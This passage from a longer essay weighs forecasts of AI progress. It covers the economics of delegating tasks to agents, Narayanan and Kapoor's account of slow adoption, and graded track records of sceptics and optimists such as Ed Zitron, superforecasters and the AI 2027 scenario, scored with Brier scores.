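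An agent need not reach 80% success before delegation pays. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent completes it 46% of the time. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes and the person redoes every failure, the expected human time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes

This saves about an hour. If checking takes 100 minutes, the expected time rises to 197 minutes, which is longer than the person would take working alone. Whether the same agent saves time therefore depends on how long its work takes to check. Agents suit work where mistakes are obvious, even if they make many of them.

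This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail so often. In a survey, the typical researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These hypothetical choices are weak evidence of productivity, but they suggest that an agent with a 16-minute horizon can help with longer jobs.

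According to TechRadar's account of the same report, however, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. A company that counts completed tasks but not the hours spent on corrections will overestimate its gains.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor turn such problems into a general account of how technology spreads. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. By calling AI normal, they mean that it will change society through a series of steps, each with its own speed. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, some people start to use them, and eventually whole industries reorganise their work to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to take decades.

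Their main precedent is electric power. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned buildings and production lines around many smaller motors, and trained workers and managers to use them. A model that drafts contracts may likewise save a law firm little time until the firm changes who reviews the drafts, how it charges clients and who is responsible for mistakes.

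Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from reliability. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a hospital or bank needs to know how often it fails and what happens when it does. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The need for evidence of safety slows adoption further in high-risk work, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should.

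The analogy with electricity does not establish the date, because a company can start using new software in an afternoon and an AI agent may be able to help with the reorganisation. But unlike many predictions that progress will slow, the essay provides a mechanism. Companies have to change jobs, contracts and responsibilities, and a better model makes only some of those changes easier.

In software, too, a better tool can raise activity more than results. AI may help programmers write code much faster while testing, design and decisions about what to build take as long as before. Programmers may also discard some of the extra code, or spend the time they save on improvements too small to count as a release. Faster coding also does little to increase downloads, which depend on whether anyone wants the software.

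OpenAI sees the same problem in its own research. Its staff now write more code and run more experiments, but computing power has also grown, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. It therefore expects research to speed up less than these measures suggest.

### Which forecasts the argument challenges

"AI as Normal Technology" mostly disputes forecasts about AI's effects. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a diagnostic model, the delay is not evidence of how good the model will be by then. A flat number of software releases also wouldn't show that AI had stopped getting better at programming. Someone could agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still expect an AI system to match any researcher by 2030.

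One part of their argument does concern AI's abilities. They hold that much of the knowledge a job requires is unwritten, and that AI developers can acquire it only by using their systems in real workplaces and learning from the results. If so, slow adoption would also slow improvement in those abilities. This is most plausible where mistakes are dangerous or feedback takes years, as in medicine. It applies much less to mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

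AI companies also face few of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. OpenAI does not have to persuade a regulator or a cautious customer before its own researchers use a new agent, and it has a strong commercial reason to make the agent work. By October, its typical researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Reluctance to adopt AI cannot explain low success rates at OpenAI, so the company's data are a more direct test of ability than figures from the wider economy.

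That makes Naam's critique the more serious one for forecasts of rapid self-improvement. Such forecasts require AI to automate research inside a few companies, which could happen while most other employers are still deciding whether to buy it. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote. In November, its researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

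## How dated predictions by sceptics and optimists turned out

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. A wrong forecast can show that its author misunderstood how progress works, but only forecasts with clear terms can be judged right or wrong.

### What a grader needs

Grading a prediction requires a date, an outcome that others can measure, and a probability. All three are present in "There is a 70% chance that an AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" and missing from "AI progress is about to slow."

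The probability matters because a confident mistake should count for more than a hesitant one. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Giving a 60% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, while giving it 99% scores 0.98.

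Many predictions on both sides are too incomplete to score clearly. Ed Zitron, a technology columnist and prominent AI sceptic, told Vanity Fair that language models are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry once you remove the "insane financialization", according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a blog post about his record. His estimate has no date and no rule for what to remove. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay, mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, but added that "maybe it won't be beaten for years". Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, which fits neither prediction well. To its credit, the essay says that AI solving mathematics might invalidate its other predictions.

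*2025 in AI predictions* includes an optimistic forecast from 2024 that models "effectively" as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025 and write more than 40 tokens a second. The date, memory and speed are exact, but the grader has to decide what "effectively" means. In the same collection, Jessica Taylor predicted in 2023 that models would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy. Her example was a request for 20 words with exact numbers of double and triple repetitions. She later marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

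### Luu's review of Zitron

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu graded Ed Zitron's predictions because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. Luu got the idea from a Reddit post that listed Zitron's failures, but he suspected the post might be selective because it came from a forum for people who favour faster AI progress.

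He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the articles it linked to. He thought ChatGPT had misread some of the articles, usually in ways that would have counted against Zitron. He dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable, unresolved or almost certain to come true.

For example, the Reddit post counted it as a failure that OpenAI had not collapsed within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gave no credit for this, because a company that is losing money has to do one or the other. Counting such predictions can make a bad record look good. Suppose someone makes ten informative predictions with 99.9% confidence, all wrong, and 90 predictions of near-certain events, all right. Their average Brier score is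 0.10, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

Luu says he has no strong position for or against AI progress and no particular financial interest in it beyond index funds and some early-stage investments. He had previously found well-known futurists mostly wrong, but had also argued repeatedly that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers. His grading is a bigger concern than his investments, because he worked alone, thought most of the material was nonsense, and admitted that reading so much bad reasoning made it hard to stay careful. After publication, he corrected his reading of one prediction, which he had taken to be about GPT-5 but was probably about GPT-4.5. His verdict that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything" is therefore less reliable than his individual examples.

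Luu's most detailed example is about whether companies are in decline. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that technology companies were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. He also named Google and Microsoft. Luu compared these claims with the companies' results.

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Profit growth, first half of 2026 |
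|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

For his claim about Meta, Zitron cited an apparent fall in Facebook's monthly users. Luu thinks the data came from an outside tracking firm, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. Zitron also blamed a Google executive for making search worse. Luu agrees that search has serious problems, but points out that Google earns more money when advertisements look more like search results. The decline in search quality that Zitron noticed was therefore not evidence of falling revenue, at least in the short term.

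A defender could reply that some of Microsoft's and Google's growth comes from renting computers to AI companies they have funded. Zitron described similar deals between Anthropic and its investors Google and Amazon in 2024. But such deals don't explain Meta's growth, because Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

Zitron also said that someone at Google deserved to be fired for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu thinks the wording of some of Zitron's claims implies at least 99.9999% confidence, which would be justified only if no more than about one in a million such predictions turned out wrong.

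### Why Zitron expected models to stop improving

Unlike many sceptics, Zitron proposed a mechanism. In *Bubble Trouble* (2024), he argued that developers were running out of good text and that synthetic data couldn't replace it. He cited Villalobos on the coming shortage and the research on model collapse. He reasoned that models make mistakes, so training new models on their output would pass the mistakes on. He acknowledged that he was conflating text that companies generate for training with AI-written text that spreads across the web.

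By late 2024 Zitron had gone further, writing in *Godot Isn't Making it* that generative AI had peaked and that "The models aren't going to get better." He added that probabilistic models invent facts, and that this problem might never go away with current technology.

Part of this was a good forecast. In April 2024 he asked readers to consider that GPT-5 might not be a big advance on GPT-4, partly because of a lack of training data. That November, the press reported disappointing results from OpenAI's Orion model, and a lack of training data was one likely cause.

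He wrongly concluded that developers had no other way to make progress. He wrote that OpenAI's "only other choice" was to attach its reasoning model to its main language model, and he mocked the idea that this would achieve much. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning then produced large gains.

Luu thinks people could have seen this mistake at the time. Within minutes of learning about reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, he thought of several ways to generate useful training data. He also noted in 2024 that a programmer could improve AI-written code by running it in a loop until it compiled and passed its tests. Both methods have a way to catch the model's mistakes, so neither needs a model that never makes them.

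Zitron also claimed that models had already stopped improving. In late 2024 he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Taken literally, these statements imply almost no progress between late 2023 and early 2026. Luu allows for some exaggeration and notes that Zitron acknowledged limited improvement in mid-2026.

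The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) checks another 2024 claim, that generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient". By its account, GPT-4's level of ability now costs about a thousandth of what it did at GPT-4's release.

Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025. Most of the later ones he saw were either impossible to falsify or not yet due. Zitron himself had written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Leaving out dates protects a forecaster from being wrong, but it removes most of what readers could learn from the forecast.

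### The financial case

In the June essay *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) first makes a financial argument, that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that each gigawatt will cost $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron gives a total of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but his figures multiply to between $15.2 trillion and $19 trillion.

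He estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year and would have to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $1 trillion a year, borrowing $15.2 trillion would take 15 years. On these figures, companies will build many of the planned data centres late or never. The Argument notes that this weakens his claim that companies will end up with more computing power than they can sell, because delays would reduce the surplus.

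In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, Zitron says that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their cash flow from the third quarter of 2026, which can easily be checked against their accounts. He also says that they need at least $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030, but this is harder to grade because he would have to specify which revenue counts and what should happen if the companies fall short.

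Zitron could still be right that AI companies will run into financial trouble, even though he was wrong about the models' progress. Many internet companies failed after the dot-com boom while the internet kept growing. In 2024 he reasoned that AI tools were expensive and not yet very useful, so their makers would run out of money unless the tools improved a great deal. The Argument considers that reasoning sound as far as it went, but the tools did improve. It criticises him for now relying much more on accusing AI companies of fraud.

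Figures that Zitron published in June make the accusation that OpenAI invented its revenue less plausible. They put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The revenue averages about $1.1 billion a month, which fits OpenAI's claims of $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion a month by March 2026. The losses do support his view that the business is expensive to run.

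The Argument also outlines a stronger case for a bubble. It cites an Epoch AI analysis that found OpenAI earned money by running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. AI is most useful for coding, and American programmers and software testers earn about $250 billion a year in total. The Argument says this market alone probably could not justify all the planned data centres if models stopped improving.

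A financial crash could also slow technical progress because developers would have less money for training and experiments, but a company with other sources of income could carry on.

### What good forecasters expected

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction on other subjects, have underestimated AI too. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system achieved that score in July 2025. The forecast's Brier score is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

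One such miss proves little by itself. If a forecaster correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of 50 independent events, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will happen, so anyone looking back for a striking failure would probably find one. A pattern of misses in the same direction is better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported one, saying that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

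That finding concerns benchmarks, so it does not show that the experts also underestimate how soon AI will transform ordinary work. Naam's comparison of test scores with real tasks gives a reason to judge benchmark forecasts separately from forecasts about work.

AI specialists made similar mistakes in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. This is below METR's central estimate for Anthropic, but his highest figure matches the bottom of METR's range, so his forecast may have been only slightly too low.

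### The optimists' dates

Optimists have missed dates as well. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Researchers don't generally accept that any system fit that description by either date, though "smarter" is too vague for a test to settle the matter. Luu mentions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011.

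Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has also faced questions about his record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects examples from his career. Its author had the impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage, and at first planned to say so outright. The essay deliberately focuses on the negative side of his record, so it can't show how often he was right.

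Daniel Kokotajlo's record is more mixed. Williams says that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded that scenario and found that events had moved more slowly than it described.

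After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This does not overturn the earlier grading, because METR measured acceleration at a single company and with a wide margin of error. A detailed scenario is also hard to grade as a whole. If it contains ten independent claims, each 90% likely, there is a 35% chance that all will come true.

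Some clearer forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of the year. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a programmer expects language models to plateau, based on how they fail at real coding problems. The author admits to "just guessing", so readers have little reason to trust the forecast.

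The median date in a crowd forecast can move later even when nobody has learned anything about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within one year and a 50% chance within two. If the first year passes without it, 70% of the original probability remains. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave the event a 65% chance, which is more than two years after that forecast was made.

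This may explain part of the change on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 the median was August 2028. The definition may also matter, because it requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game, and forecasters may doubt that anyone will run the right tests. The change is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

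### What a track record can show

A failed forecast casts the most doubt on the reasoning behind it. Zitron expected a shortage of text to stop models from improving, but they improved anyway. That makes the same reasoning less credible when someone repeats it with a later date. The failure casts less doubt on his figures for data-centre debt, which depend on different evidence.

A correct forecast can also rest on a mistaken explanation. Someone in 2022 might have predicted an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, believing that larger pretraining runs would be enough. The date would have been right, but developers had by then added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Marcus says that events have confirmed his December 2022 predictions about AI-generated misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots. If so, he understood some of the harms well, but those predictions don't show whether neural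 networks need symbols to reason.

A forecaster's score also depends on who does the grading. Kurzweil's admirers cite 86% accuracy for a set of his predictions, but Luu scored the same set at 7%. Forecasters who grade themselves may be too generous, though Taylor and the AI Futures Project both reported unfavourable results for their own forecasts.

The best-known forecasters are also a poor sample. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions that each have a 50% chance of being right, about one person will get all ten right by luck, and may become famous for it. Certainty also attracts publicity. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that provocative positions attract attention, which encourages people to take even stronger ones until the opinion becomes part of their identity.

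*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* criticises the media for repeatedly presenting Zitron as the AI sceptic when more careful critics are available. His failed predictions are therefore little evidence against Ord's arithmetic or Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption. For an earlier review, Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list so that he wouldn't be choosing the worst ones himself, but the list still favoured famous people. It is fairer to compare people who answered the same dated questions before anyone knew the results, as the forecasters did in the 2022 tournament.
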